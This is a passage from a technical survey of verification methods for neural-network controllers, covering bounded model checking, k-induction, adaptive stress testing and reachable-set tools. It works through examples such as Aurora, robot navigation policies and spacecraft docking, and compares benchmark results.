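The solver found a collision for 752 of the 780 policies, and a collision or a loop for 778. It found neither for the other two, which were both trained with PPO.

PPO had the fewest collisions, but its policies got stuck in the alternating loop more often than those trained with Reinforce. Reinforce policies had an odd bias to the right, which was the direction of 120 of their 125 full circles. The comparison is least reliable for full circles, because 270 of DDQN's 520 queries produced no answer, nearly all because they reached the 12-hour limit.

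To exclude near-ties between actions, the researchers measured the gap between the highest and second-highest scores in about 4,000 ordinary decisions for each algorithm. They counted a collision only if the score for moving forward exceeded the others by more than the gap found in three quarters of those decisions. For the loops, they divided the required gap by the number of evaluations in the query.

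The same precaution weakens the UNSAT answers, because for a collision query they rule out only collisions where the scores differ by that margin. The policy may still drive into an obstacle when the scores are closer together.

Reinforce and PPO train policies that choose their actions at random, but the researchers made these policies deterministic by always taking the action with the highest score. A robot that still acted at random would eventually break out of an alternating loop. This limitation does not apply to DDQN's 260 alternating loops, because its policies already pick the action with the highest estimated value.

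Amir and colleagues then ran policies on a real Turtlebot and confirmed that those with violations misbehaved. They also show a simulated robot turning right and left without end in one arena. When an obstacle is added 30 degrees to its left, the robot escapes the loop and reaches the target, so simulated tests in an arena with that obstacle would not have revealed the problem.

### Choosing between the two that passed

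A policy could pass all six queries by staying far from obstacles, so the researchers also gave each policy a "bravery" score. They used binary search to find the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which the policy could still choose to move forward. Searching between 0.18 and 1 meter, to the nearest centimeter, takes about seven queries. A shorter distance gives a higher score.

One of the two surviving policies could move forward when the obstacle was slightly more than 0.42 meters away, while the other never did so at less than 0.88 meters. The researchers prefer the first because a policy that keeps such a large distance takes longer routes and may never reach a target next to an obstacle. They had first used the violations to reject 778 policies with good success rates, then used further queries to choose between the remaining two.

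The study also shows why a developer should repeat the checks after more training. Each random seed had produced five policies at different stages of training, and the researchers looked for cases in which an earlier policy avoided full circles but a later one did not. They found 21 such cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO. The low count for PPO fits its design, which prevents large changes between updates. With DDQN, extra training often undid something the policy had learned, even though its success rate stayed high.

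### Docking a spacecraft

More recent case studies apply the multi-step approach to aerospace and emphasize proofs more than counterexamples. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) worked with GE Aerospace Research and the US Air Force on a controller that steers one spacecraft toward another. The state is the position and velocity in two dimensions, and the network chooses the thrust in each direction.

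The physics suits a solver well. For a fixed time step, the standard equations give the next position and velocity as a weighted sum of the current ones and the thrust. T can therefore be exact, without the enclosures that a pendulum needs. The speed limit is less convenient. At distance r from the other spacecraft, the speed must not exceed

0.2 + 0.002054·r

meters per second, and both speed and distance involve square roots. Mandal and colleagues replaced each square root by the largest of many linear expressions, one for each of 400 directions. The resulting upper and lower bounds differ by only about 0.003%, so a trajectory that breaks the approximate limit either breaks the real one or comes extremely close to it.

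They also changed the controller to make it easier to verify. They cut the two hidden layers from 256 neurons each to 20 and replaced the hyperbolic tangents with ReLUs. They removed the speed and the speed limit from the network's inputs because these had encouraged irregular trajectories. They started the spacecraft within 5 meters of its target instead of 150, which reduced the area of possible starting positions by a factor of 900 and made the speed limit almost constant. The limit is about 0.21 meters per second at 5 meters, compared with 0.51 at 150.

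With these changes, Mandal and colleagues proved that the spacecraft eventually reaches the docking region. Several methods based on sets of reachable states failed on the same controller. Those failures are not counterexamples, because such a method can fail simply because its over-approximation is too loose.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) is an overview of a US research program that sponsored work on this problem with researchers at Stanford. It describes proofs that the spacecraft always docks and never does so too fast. It presents these proofs as state of the art, but also as showing the limits of current methods, which work for systems with few inputs, few actions and fairly simple dynamics.

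The docking problem has since become a benchmark for other closed-loop methods. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), a conventional linear controller does most of the steering and a neural network adds a limited correction. That network learned from examples instead of trial and error, so the study tests closed-loop verification but not a deep reinforcement-learning policy. Zangooei and colleagues' 2026 checks of Pensieve and Aurora add no trajectories because they concern single decisions.

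## What a limit on path length leaves open, and how proofs go past it

Three of the ten requirements in the first whiRL study ended with "no counterexample up to k", where k was 8 or 10. An UNSAT answer at depth k means that no sequence of k states that starts in I and obeys T contains a violation. Longer sequences could still contain one, so Eliyahu and colleagues call bounded model checking incomplete.

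This matters more when a failure takes longer to develop. If the braking vehicle starts 50 to 60 units from the obstacle instead of 5 to 6, with a speed of up to 2, the earliest possible crash is at depth 26. Every query up to depth 25 is then UNSAT because the vehicle can't have reached the obstacle yet.

For some requirements, though, depth 1 is enough. Aurora's queries allow any state as the initial state (I = true), so every state that a long run could reach is also a possible first state. UNSAT at depth 1 therefore proves a safety property for runs of any length. The limit matters for safety only when I excludes some states, but it matters for liveness even when I = true, because a liveness violation is a sequence of states.

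Aurora's fourth requirement, that the rate eventually falls when heavy loss persists, is of this second kind. The search to depth 8 covered patterns of up to seven steps, or about a third of a second if each interval lasts 50 milliseconds. A longer pattern could still exist, and so could an endless run that never repeats.

Tasks that always end have a longest run, so a bounded search could in principle cover them completely. Pensieve's longest query, at depth 8, describes a 36-second video. A ten-minute video has 150 chunks and would need depth 149, with 149 copies of a 384-neuron network.

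### The cost of one more state

Because k copies of a network with n ReLUs have 2^(kn) combinations of phases, each extra state multiplies Aurora's worst case by 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. The running times that Eliyahu and colleagues measured for the fourth requirement grew much more slowly than that, but still too fast to go far:

| Depth k | ReLUs in the query | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 48 to 144 | seconds |
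| 4 to 6 | 192 to 288 | minutes |
| 7 and 8 | 336 and 384 | hours |
| 9 and 10 | 432 and 480 | no answer within 24 hours |

For example, times of 10 seconds at depth 3 and 10 hours at depth 8 would fit this table, and would mean that each extra state multiplies the time by about five. At that rate, a computer ten times as fast could search only one or two states deeper in the same time, and depth 20 would take hundreds of thousands of years.

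Solving time depends on more than the number of ReLUs. Aurora's first requirement, about excellent links, took only seconds to search to depth 10, even with the same 480 ReLUs. A likely reason is that "excellent" confines every input to a very narrow range, which fixes the phase of many ReLUs in advance, while the fourth requirement puts no upper limit on the sending ratios. Pensieve's queries took a few seconds at depth 2 and about an hour at depth 8.

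### Why no method settles every case

Without a limit on path length, no algorithm can determine for every system whether a failure trajectory exists. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) prove this in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* for neural controllers in environments that piecewise-linear constraints can describe. This is because such a controller and its environment, running in a loop, can simulate any computer program.

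A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Four numbers describe it at any moment: its internal state, the symbol it is reading, and two decimals that encode the tape to the left and to the right. If the tape to the right reads 1, 2, 0, the number is 0.120. To move right one place, the system multiplies by 10 to get 1.20, takes the 1 as the new symbol and keeps 0.20. If the tape contains only the digits 0, 1 and 2, a few ReLUs can pick out the leading digit exactly, and the rest is addition and multiplication by constants. A solver that could always decide whether the loop reaches a given state could therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible.

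The argument depends on numbers with unlimited digits. A real computer stores finitely many digits, so its state space is finite and every question about it can be answered in principle. This helps very little in practice. Aurora's 30 inputs, for example, have 2⁹⁶⁰ possible bit patterns in single precision.

With a fixed limit on length, the problem is decidable again. Proving a bounded safety property is coNP-complete, as is proving a property of a single network evaluation, although unrolling makes the problem larger. Some bounded requirements are harder, such as "whatever the environment does first, its later responses can still lead to the goal". If the environment has b possible responses at each step, k steps branch into bᵏ runs, and the solver may have to consider all of them together. Checking such requirements is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with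 a polynomial amount of memory.

Undecidability rules out a method that always works, but many particular systems have short proofs.

### Induction over several states

One way to get such a proof is k-induction. It has two parts. The first is an ordinary bounded search, which shows that the first k states of every run are safe. The second drops the initial states and looks for k safe states in a row, anywhere in the state space, followed by an unsafe one:

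∃ x₁, …, xₖ₊₁ : T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ, xₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬B(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xₖ) ∧ B(xₖ₊₁).

If both queries are UNSAT, the system is safe on runs of any length. The first bad state of any run would have to come after at least k safe ones, and the second UNSAT result rules this out.

If the second query is SAT, nothing follows, because the run that the solver found may start in a state that the system never reaches. The braking vehicle with a starting speed of at most 1.4 runs into exactly this problem. It never crashes, but with k = 2 the solver can return these states, written as (distance, speed):

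(3, 2), (1, 2), (−1, 0).

The first two states are safe, the third is a crash, and both transitions obey the equations. However, no vehicle in this system ever travels at speed 2.

A larger k does not help, because the solver can extend this run backwards with (5, 2), then (7, 2), and so on, since the network does not brake at those distances. For every k, some run of k safe states leads to a crash, so k-induction alone cannot prove this vehicle safe.

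What the solver lacks is the fact that the speed stays at or below 1.4. This condition is an invariant: it holds in every initial state, and because the brake can only lower the speed, every transition preserves it. Once the engineer adds v ≤ 1.4 to the query, the proof goes through. The third distance is

d₃ = d₂ − v₂ = (d₁ − v₁) − (v₁ − ReLU(3 − d₁)) = d₁ + ReLU(3 − d₁) − 2v₁.

The first two terms add up to 3 or d₁, whichever is larger, so d₃ is at least 3 − 2.8 = 0.2. The first two states of a real run are also safe, with distances of at least 5 and 3.6, so the vehicle never crashes.

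With k = 1 the same invariant would not be enough, because (0.5, 1.4) is a safe state that leads straight to a crash. An engineer who wanted a proof with k = 1 would need a stronger invariant, such as

v ≤ 1.4, d ≥ 0.2 and d − v ≥ 0.2.

All three conditions hold at the start, and if all three hold before a transition, they also hold after it. But the third is much less obvious than a speed limit. Using two states instead of one lets the solver work out the third condition, but requires another copy of the network.

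### Alternating between search and proof

Amir and colleagues built k-induction into whiRL 2.0. The tool starts at k = 1 and runs two queries, a bounded search and an induction query. If the bounded search returns SAT, the tool has found a violation and stops. If the induction query returns UNSAT, it has a proof and stops. Otherwise it raises k by 1 and runs both queries again, until time runs out. Without the speed invariant, the tool would run until the timeout on the braking vehicle, because the bounded search would never return SAT and the induction query would never return UNSAT.

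For a liveness property, the induction query looks for k states in a row without a good one, starting anywhere:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ).

Unlike the loop query in the first whiRL, this query does not require a state to repeat. UNSAT means that every k consecutive states include a good one. This rules out loops of any length that contain no good state, as well as the endless runs without loops that Eliyahu and colleagues left to future work. It is also stronger than proving that the system eventually reaches a good state, because it limits how long the system can go without one.

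With this query, Amir and colleagues proved Aurora's fourth requirement at k = 5 in about 4.5 hours, using five copies of the network. They showed that in any five successive states with heavy loss and almost no extra delay, the network lowers the rate at least once. The earlier search had used up to eight copies and hours of computing without determining whether the requirement holds, with a query that could not have proved it.

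The Pensieve proof shows less than it seems to. It took about 20 minutes at k = 1, so each query covers one evaluation of the network. The assumptions include the constant download times between 4 and 15 seconds described earlier, and the formula in the appendix also fixes the buffer at 4 seconds and the last chunk at the second-lowest quality. The requirement is that the quality should come down on a slow connection, but the formula requires only that the highest quality never gets the top score. In the first whiRL study, any choice above the lowest quality counted against the controller. A network that chose the second-highest quality on a connection this slow would satisfy the new formula and still pause the video constantly.

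### Searching for a threshold

The vehicle's invariant came from looking at its equations. For Aurora, the user chooses an output condition and the inputs or outputs to vary, and whiRL 2.0 narrows the range by binary search to find useful bounds.

One of these searches looks for a limit on how much Aurora can cut its rate on an excellent link. The first whiRL had already shown that the network may lower the rate there, and Amir and colleagues bound the size of the cut. Suppose the search starts with a range from 0 to 16. The solver first checks whether the network's output can be −8 or lower. If it can't, the next test is at −4. If the output can be that low, the limit lies between 4 and 8. Eleven such queries narrow the range to less than 0.01. Each query concerns a single evaluation of the network, and the whole search takes a few seconds. A limit of 4 would mean that Aurora never divides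 its rate by more than 1.1 in one step.

A second search looks for the level of packet loss above which Aurora always slows down. The user sets an upper limit P on the sending ratio, and the tool searches for the lowest value L such that the rate falls whenever all ten ratios are between L and P. It stops once it has L to within 1, which is rather coarse because a ratio of 2 means that half the packets are lost and a ratio of 3 means two thirds. As printed, the algorithm also returns P if every test fails, without having tested P, so that result would need one more query.

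Both results, which Amir and colleagues call invariants, describe what the network does in one step for a certain range of inputs. They are not invariants in the sense used for the vehicle, because nothing keeps Aurora's later inputs in that range. The next interval can bring more or less loss. An invariant in the vehicle's sense also could not separate Aurora's initial states from its bad ones, because I = true makes every state initial, including the bad ones. The thresholds are still useful to an engineer who has to decide when a hand-written rule should override the network.

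### A proof that contradicts a counterexample

Amir and colleagues' other proof for Aurora, that the rate eventually rises under excellent conditions, conflicts with the loop that the first whiRL found. The proof took a few seconds at k = 2, the same depth as the loop.

If x₁ and x₂ are both the state in that loop, the transition from x₁ to x₂ is allowed and neither state is good. These values satisfy the induction query at k = 2, so the solver should have returned SAT. Repeating the state also satisfies the query at every larger k. If the counterexample is correct, k-induction with any k cannot prove this requirement for the same network and thresholds.

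A mix-up between two requirements would explain the conflict. Eliyahu and colleagues listed "the rate does not stay the same for ever" as property 1 and "the rate eventually rises" as property 2. Amir and colleagues call theirs property 1 and introduce it as one of two liveness properties that the first whiRL could not verify. That description fits properties 1 and 4, for which the earlier search found no counterexample, but not property 2. A proof that the rate eventually *changes* would also be compatible with the loop, in which the rate changes at every step.

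The wording of the later paper is evidence against this explanation. The paper states that the network eventually outputs positive values, and the formula in its appendix has "output > 0". When Amir and colleagues presented the work in October 2021, their slides used the original numbering and listed "eventual change" and "eventual increase" separately, so the team knew the difference. The slides give k = 2 for the increase, but that number fits both the old counterexample and the new proof.

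The two papers may also have used different networks. Both describe an Aurora with ten intervals of history and 48 neurons, but only the later paper says that these neurons form a single hidden layer. Even if both numbers stayed the same, retraining can change the weights. The thresholds may also differ, since the later paper's appendix uses ε where the earlier paper uses 0.01, and an ε below 0.01 could exclude the loop. However, the later paper cites the earlier one for showing that Aurora can lower its rate under excellent conditions, and the loop is the earlier paper's only counterexample of that kind. Amir and colleagues therefore rely on the loop in one place and contradict it in another, which makes a mix-up somewhat more likely than a new network.

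The papers and slides do not settle the matter, but the code might, since Amir and colleagues published their tool and experiments online. Someone could read the output condition in the k = 2 query and run the network on the history from the loop. If the condition is "output = 0", the proof concerns the other requirement. If it is "output ≤ 0" and the network still lowers the rate on that history, the query or the solver has a mistake, and the 4.5-hour proof for heavy loss would need checking too. Until someone runs these checks, the claim that Aurora eventually speeds up on an empty link is not yet safe to rely on.

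### Controllers with memory

Hosseini and colleagues extend bounded search and invariants to recurrent networks, which neither version of whiRL accepts. They combine the environment's state and the network's hidden state into one state, and let the user specify the initial hidden state. They express requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "A until B", which can be nested.

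They use three methods, none of which can settle every requirement:

| Method | "Always safe" | "Eventually reaches the goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling paths to a fixed length | can refute | can prove |
| Searching for a loop | no use | can refute |
| Searching for an invariant | can prove | can refute |

Unrolling can prove that every run eventually reaches the goal by showing that each one does so within k steps. If no run ever reaches the goal, an invariant can refute the property by proving this.

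The search for an invariant can run in two directions. One starts with the initial states and keeps adding the states that follow, until a step adds nothing new. For the braking vehicle as first described, this search would never end, because the vehicle keeps backing away to new distances. With a realistic brake, v' = ReLU(v − N(d)), every vehicle has stopped by the sixth state, at distance 3 − 2v, where v is its starting speed. The seventh state equals the sixth, so the search ends with a proof. The other direction starts with all conceivable states and applies the transition relation repeatedly, in the hope that only safe states remain.

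In the loop search, the environment and the memory must both return to earlier values, because otherwise the network might act differently the second time. Hosseini and colleagues correctly define a loop as one run that visits the same combined state twice. But their printed algorithm only checks whether the set of states possible at one time overlaps with the set possible at another, which can happen without a loop. For example, the vehicle may start at (6, 1) or (5, 1), and if it starts at (6, 1), it reaches (5, 1) after one step. The sets of possible states before and after that step therefore overlap, and the algorithm would conclude that the vehicle might never stop, although with the realistic brake it always does. If the program works as printed, a tester should replay each loop it reports.

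To answer the queries, Hosseini and colleagues first pass upper and lower bounds through the network and the environment, one step at a time. This is quick but imprecise. In their example, a small recurrent network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and an output z that also serves as its memory:

z' = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z), starting from z = 0.

The value of z always stays at 0, because the second inner ReLU is never smaller than the first. The bounds allow z to reach 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, so they can prove that z is at most 2 after two steps but not after three. When the bounds fail, the program uses them to fix as many ReLUs as it can, then runs an exact mixed-integer query.

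Hosseini and colleagues tested the invariant search on recurrent policies for a cart balancing a pole. The pole always had to stay within a given angle, and the cart within 1 unit of the center. For a policy with two layers of 16 units, the program proved this for all four angle limits, from 4.5 to 18 degrees, in about 12 seconds or less each. It found violations for a policy with a single layer of 16 units in under 3 seconds. A policy with a single layer of 32 units was much harder to check. One query took over two hours, and two reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds.

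These proofs cover only runs that start with the cart in the center and the pole upright. Hosseini and colleagues also replaced the sines and cosines in the real equations with straight-line approximations. Unless those approximations enclose the true curves, as OVERT's do, a proof for unlimited time holds only for the approximate model. Small errors matter more here than in a ten-step search because they can add up over an unlimited number of steps.

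For a pendulum that must eventually swing upright, the searches went up to 20 steps. Three of the four queries for the two-layer policy timed out.

The clearest timings come from a simulated lunar lander in random wind. The requirement was that its tilt stays below a given angle after exactly t steps. Hosseini and colleagues compared their program with RNSVerify, an earlier tool that unrolls the recurrent network into an ordinary one, and with a 2023 method by Hosseini and Lomuscio that encodes the recurrence directly. For a limit of 6 degrees, the times in seconds were:

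| Steps t | RNSVerify | 2023 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | below 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

The paper's abstract claims an order-of-magnitude improvement over the state of the art. Compared with the 2023 method, the new program is that much faster only in the first three steps, where the quick bounds are sometimes enough on their own. From step 4 to step 9 it is 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast, and at step 10 it is 3.5 to 4 times as fast, depending on the angle. In another test, with two or four controllers moving toward landmarks, the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, up to the maximum of nine.

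## Solver search compared with simulation search and reachable sets

Hosseini and colleagues ran their longest solver searches to 20 steps. Simulators can run for much longer. One benchmark for simulation-based tools, a model of five cars following each other, runs for 100 seconds with a sample every hundredth of a second, or 10,000 steps. But simulation can only find failures, not rule them out. Reachable-set tools can prove safety because they enclose every state the system could be in after each step, but they don't produce a trajectory.

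### Steering a simulator toward failure

Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures, as the humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes showed. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to guide the tests. Lee applied it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, to search for the most likely ways for two aircraft to come dangerously close. The method needs only a simulator that it can reset and advance one step at a time, so testers don't need to know how the tested system works inside.

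*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E,

where E is the set of failure states. The actions a₀, a₁ and so on belong to the environment, not to the controller under test.

For the braking vehicle with a starting speed of at most 1.4, the environment's action could be a small error e in the distance traveled per step. Suppose that these errors follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The search then goes as follows:

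1. The program resets the simulator to a starting state, such as distance 5 and speed 1.4.
2. The search algorithm chooses the error e for the next step.
3. The simulator moves the vehicle by v + e and lets the controller brake. It returns the probability of that error and whether the vehicle has crashed.
4. The program turns this into a reward. Probabilities multiply over a run while rewards add up, so the reward for each step is the logarithm of the probability. A run that ends without a failure gets a large penalty α. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes an optional extra term, βf(s), which distinguishes between such runs. For the vehicle, it could penalize runs that stay far from the obstacle more than near misses.
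5. The search algorithm learns from the rewards and starts another run, until its budget runs out.

The most likely crash from this start has no error in the first two steps and an error of 0.1 in each of the next two. The distances are 5, 3.6, 2.2, 0.7 and 0. With an allowance of 0.3 per step, the solver returned a crash with an error of 0.3 in all three steps. Each of those errors is six standard deviations from the average, so a real vehicle would almost never behave that way. Both crashes satisfy a permissive T, and a solver does not favor the more likely one unless the engineer adds probabilities to the query.

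Every trajectory found this way is executable, because the simulator has already executed it. A tester can store the starting state and the environment's actions, then replay the trajectory. If the simulator draws its own random numbers, the search can choose its random seeds instead, as *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes.

Other tools look for any failure, regardless of its probability. Most of them measure how close a run came to violating the requirement, a quantity called robustness. If the requirement is that an aircraft stays above the ground for 15 seconds, the robustness is its lowest altitude in that time. The search changes the inputs to lower this number and stops when it falls below 0.

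*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes eight such tools that took part in an annual competition. One newcomer, CRLFal, trains a neural network to produce inputs and rewards it during the run, instead of waiting until the end, for behavior that contributes to a violation. It was limited to 100 simulations. For each result, participants had to submit the inputs that caused the failure, and an organizer checked whether those inputs really violated the requirement.

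### What a search that finds nothing leaves open

For the vehicle, robustness is the smallest distance in a run, which is 3 − 2v for the slow-starting version. A robustness-guided search would quickly raise the speed to 1.4, find a smallest distance of 0.2, and fail to reduce the distance further. No crash exists in this case, but the search cannot prove this.

Three extra ReLUs can put a narrow notch in the braking network. At a distance of exactly 2.5 the network no longer brakes, but 0.00001 to either side it brakes normally. A vehicle that starts at distance 5.3 with speed 1.4 now passes through 3.9, 2.5, 1.1 and −0.3, and crashes. Only about one start in 440,000 leads to a crash. Robustness still guides the search toward higher speeds, but not toward any particular starting distance. Even at the highest speed, 1,500 random starting distances would have less than a 2% chance of hitting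 the notch.

A solver can find the notch without relying on luck. It splits the three extra ReLUs into their phases if it needs to, and one combination of phases contains the crash. The number of combinations doesn't depend on how narrow the notch is. Solver search works best in cases like this, where the network is small, the equations are exact, and the failure is so rare that nearby runs show no sign of it.

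Simulation search has the advantage when nobody can write the environment down as constraints, because it only needs to run the simulator. The competition's model of F-16 ground-collision avoidance has 16 continuous variables, non-linear equations that change from one region to another, and a separate program that switches between maneuvers. Other simulators are commercial software whose equations the tester may never see.

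If a single simulation run takes hours, even a few hundred runs may be too many. The tool ARIsTEO fits a fast approximate model to a few runs of the original simulator and searches the model for failures instead. It then replays each failure on the original simulator and uses any that do not recur there to improve the model.

### How an enclosure grows

Reachable-set tools such as NNV, Verisig and POLAR start with the set of all initial states. At each step, they compute a new set that contains every state the system could reach from the previous set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last step computed.

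The simplest such set is a box, which stores a separate range for each variable. For the vehicle without the notch, starting between distances 5 and 6 with a speed between 1 and 1.4, the boxes give these distances:

| State | Distances in the box | Distances really possible |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| x₂ | 3.6 to 5 | 3.6 to 5 |
| x₃ | 2.2 to 4 | 2.2 to 4 |
| x₄ | 0.8 to 3 | 0.8 to 3 |
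| x₅ | −0.6 to 2.8 | 0.2 to 2 |
| x₆ | −2.0 to 4.8 | 0.2 to 1.8 |

The distances at x₄ are still exact, but the box no longer records which speed goes with which distance. It contains a vehicle at distance 0.8 with speed 1.4, which would crash in the next step. In reality, a vehicle at distance 0.8 has just braked and is moving at 0.6, while one still moving at 1.4 is at least 1.6 away. At x₆ the box is more than four times too wide, although the real range has shrunk.

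An overlap with the unsafe set therefore doesn't give a failure trajectory, because there may be no start that leads to the unsafe points in the enclosure. If the enclosure lies completely inside the unsafe set, every start fails and any of them gives a real trajectory. Marzari and colleagues apply this stricter condition to a single evaluation of a network, which they count as a violation only if all the possible outputs are unsafe.

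One remedy is to use more flexible shapes. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, sets described by polynomials in shared variables, which can record that a short distance goes with a low speed. Another remedy is to divide the starting set and enclose each part separately. Everett describes a way to avoid unnecessary divisions. The program first runs random samples to find a range of outputs that certainly occur, then stops dividing any part whose enclosure lies within that range, because dividing it further could not tighten the overall result.

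### Splitting states in the middle of a run

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) brings reachable sets closer to solver search. Its method chains copies of the network and the physical equations into a single graph, one copy for each time step, much as whiRL does. The paper's tool, CLIPPER, computes linear bounds through the whole graph, so the bounds reflect how later states depend on earlier ones. It encloses smooth functions of several variables, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, between flat surfaces fitted to a grid of points.

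If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER branches, as α,β-CROWN does. It can split on the phase of a neuron or on the range of a state variable at any step of the run. For the braking vehicle, it could divide the runs at x₃ into those with a distance above 3 and those below. This would fix the phase of the third ReLU in each group, as Reluplex's split did. To choose a split, CLIPPER uses gradients to estimate which one would tighten the bounds most.

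In principle, the branch-and-bound algorithm ends with either a proof or a counterexample, which consists of an initial state and a list of disturbances that a tester could replay. But the pseudocode doesn't specify how to search for the counterexample, and the version used in the experiments returns only "verified" or "inconclusive", so the paper reports no unsafe trajectory found by branch and bound. Four of the twelve test requirements turned out to be false, but the evidence came from a separate program that sampled random runs.

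For the other eight requirements, the times in seconds were as follows, with a dash where a tool reached no result or couldn't handle the benchmark:

| Benchmark (state variables, steps) | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control (6, 50) | 0.5 | 12.0 | 111.0 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – |
| Cart with rotating weight (4, 20) | 0.7 | 562.0 | 984.0 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – |
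| Unicycle (4, 50) | 79.1 | 3,941.0 | 16,348.0 | 13.3 | – | – |
| Attitude control (6, 30) | 3.5 | – | – | – | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Navigation, standard controller (4, 30) | 865.1 | – | – | 265.1 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust controller (4, 30) | 105.5 | – | – | 7.4 | – | – |
| Quadrotor (12, 50) | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking (4, 40) | – | – | – | – | – | – |

OVERTVerify is the verifier built on OVERT's straight-line enclosures, and OvertPoly is a later, related tool. Both turn the closed loop into a mixed-integer program. CLIPPER took 79 seconds on the unicycle, OvertPoly took more than an hour, and OVERTVerify took 4.5 hours. Akinwande and colleagues say that CLIPPER is the fastest tool on most of the benchmarks it solves, but they count the four false requirements as solved when a tool finishes computing its enclosures. CLIPPER was the fastest on only two of the six requirements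 it proved.

CLIPPER never split a neuron in these tests. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, but a first pass left only seven of them undecided, and most of the slack came from the physical equations. Combining both kinds of split remains untested on large networks.

Akinwande and colleagues also tried a harder problem, an emergency braking system whose network receives a generated camera image instead of the distance. Earlier researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and used simulation and α,β-CROWN to classify them as safe or unsafe, but 3,868 remained undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these. One of its methods ignores the network and checks whether drag alone would stop the vehicle in time if the brake were never used.

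### The 2026 competition

The same annual competition has a category for neural-network controllers, with 12 benchmarks, some of which include several test cases. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, list these results:

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

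The tools didn't all attempt the same cases. One of CORA's proofs, for a cart balancing a pole, covers a smaller starting set than the benchmark specifies. One of immrax's two violations is doubtful. The results table lists the attitude-control requirement as violated, but according to the text, immrax proved it, as the other three tools did.

CORA and JuliaReach found the violations by simulation and used enclosures to confirm them. CORA simulates random runs, and when one fails, it encloses that single run to rule out rounding or the simulator's time steps as the cause. JuliaReach does the same with a run from one chosen starting point. A double pendulum's failure was easy to find. When every variable starts at its highest allowed value, the pendulum leaves the safe region within 18 control periods, and JuliaReach confirmed this in 0.4 seconds. JuliaReach took almost 14 minutes to prove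 that a second controller meets the requirement.

The report describes the controllers in two of the benchmarks as trained by reinforcement learning. In one of these benchmarks, a robot must drive to a goal around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to prove that a controller with standard training does this, and 2.3 seconds for a controller whose training took whole sets of possible states into account.

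The other is a larger version of the spacecraft docking problem, and no tool has solved it. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the non-linear speed limit. The starting set also leaves little room for error. A spacecraft in the set's nearest corner can already be moving at 0.396 meters per second, where the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure that is 2% too wide would overlap with the unsafe states almost immediately. With the range of starting speeds halved, JuliaReach found a proof in 7 seconds.

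Comparing the competition with *Closing the Loop* also shows how much the results depend on how time is modeled. The competition's physical systems change continuously, while *Closing the Loop* advances them in fixed time steps. Of the four requirements that are false in *Closing the Loop*, only the one for an airplane is also false in the competition. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the other three, two for the cart with a rotating weight and one for a single pendulum. A failing run of the cart in the version with half-second steps is therefore a spurious counterexample for the continuous system. The pendulum also fails in immrax's version, where the network adjusts its output continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds.

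### The approaches side by side

| | Solver search | Simulation search | Reachable sets | CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete trajectory | Yes, but it may be spurious if T is permissive | Yes, already run in the simulator | Only with a separate simulation | Possible in principle, none reported |
| Proof | Up to depth k, or for any length with k-induction | No | Up to the last step computed | Up to the last step computed |
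| Dynamics allowed | Linear pieces, or curves enclosed by them | Anything that runs | Known equations, including smooth non-linear ones | Known equations, including smooth non-linear ones |
| State variables | 30 for Aurora, most of them copied from the previous state | 16 in the F-16 model, with no fixed limit | 12 for the quadrotor | 6 in its largest proof |
| Steps | About 10 for whiRL, 20 for Hosseini and colleagues | 10,000 in the five-car model | 50 for the quadrotor, 500 for the cart and pole | 50 |

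The last two rows make solver search look weaker than it is. The unicycle starts within a square with sides of 0.05 and at speeds within a range of 0.01, whereas Aurora's queries allow any history. A method that follows a small group of similar runs can cover many more steps than one that considers every situation at once. Aurora's environment also leaves three numbers almost free at each step, so an enclosure of its states would soon contain nearly every possible state.

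None of these experiments fairly tests which approach is best at finding unsafe trajectories. The competition's two categories share no benchmark. In the simulation category, participants ran the tools on their own machines, and some gave the tools extra help. For example, ATheNA's engineers studied each model and wrote search hints by hand. Their hint for the F-16 was to start with as much roll and as little pitch as possible.

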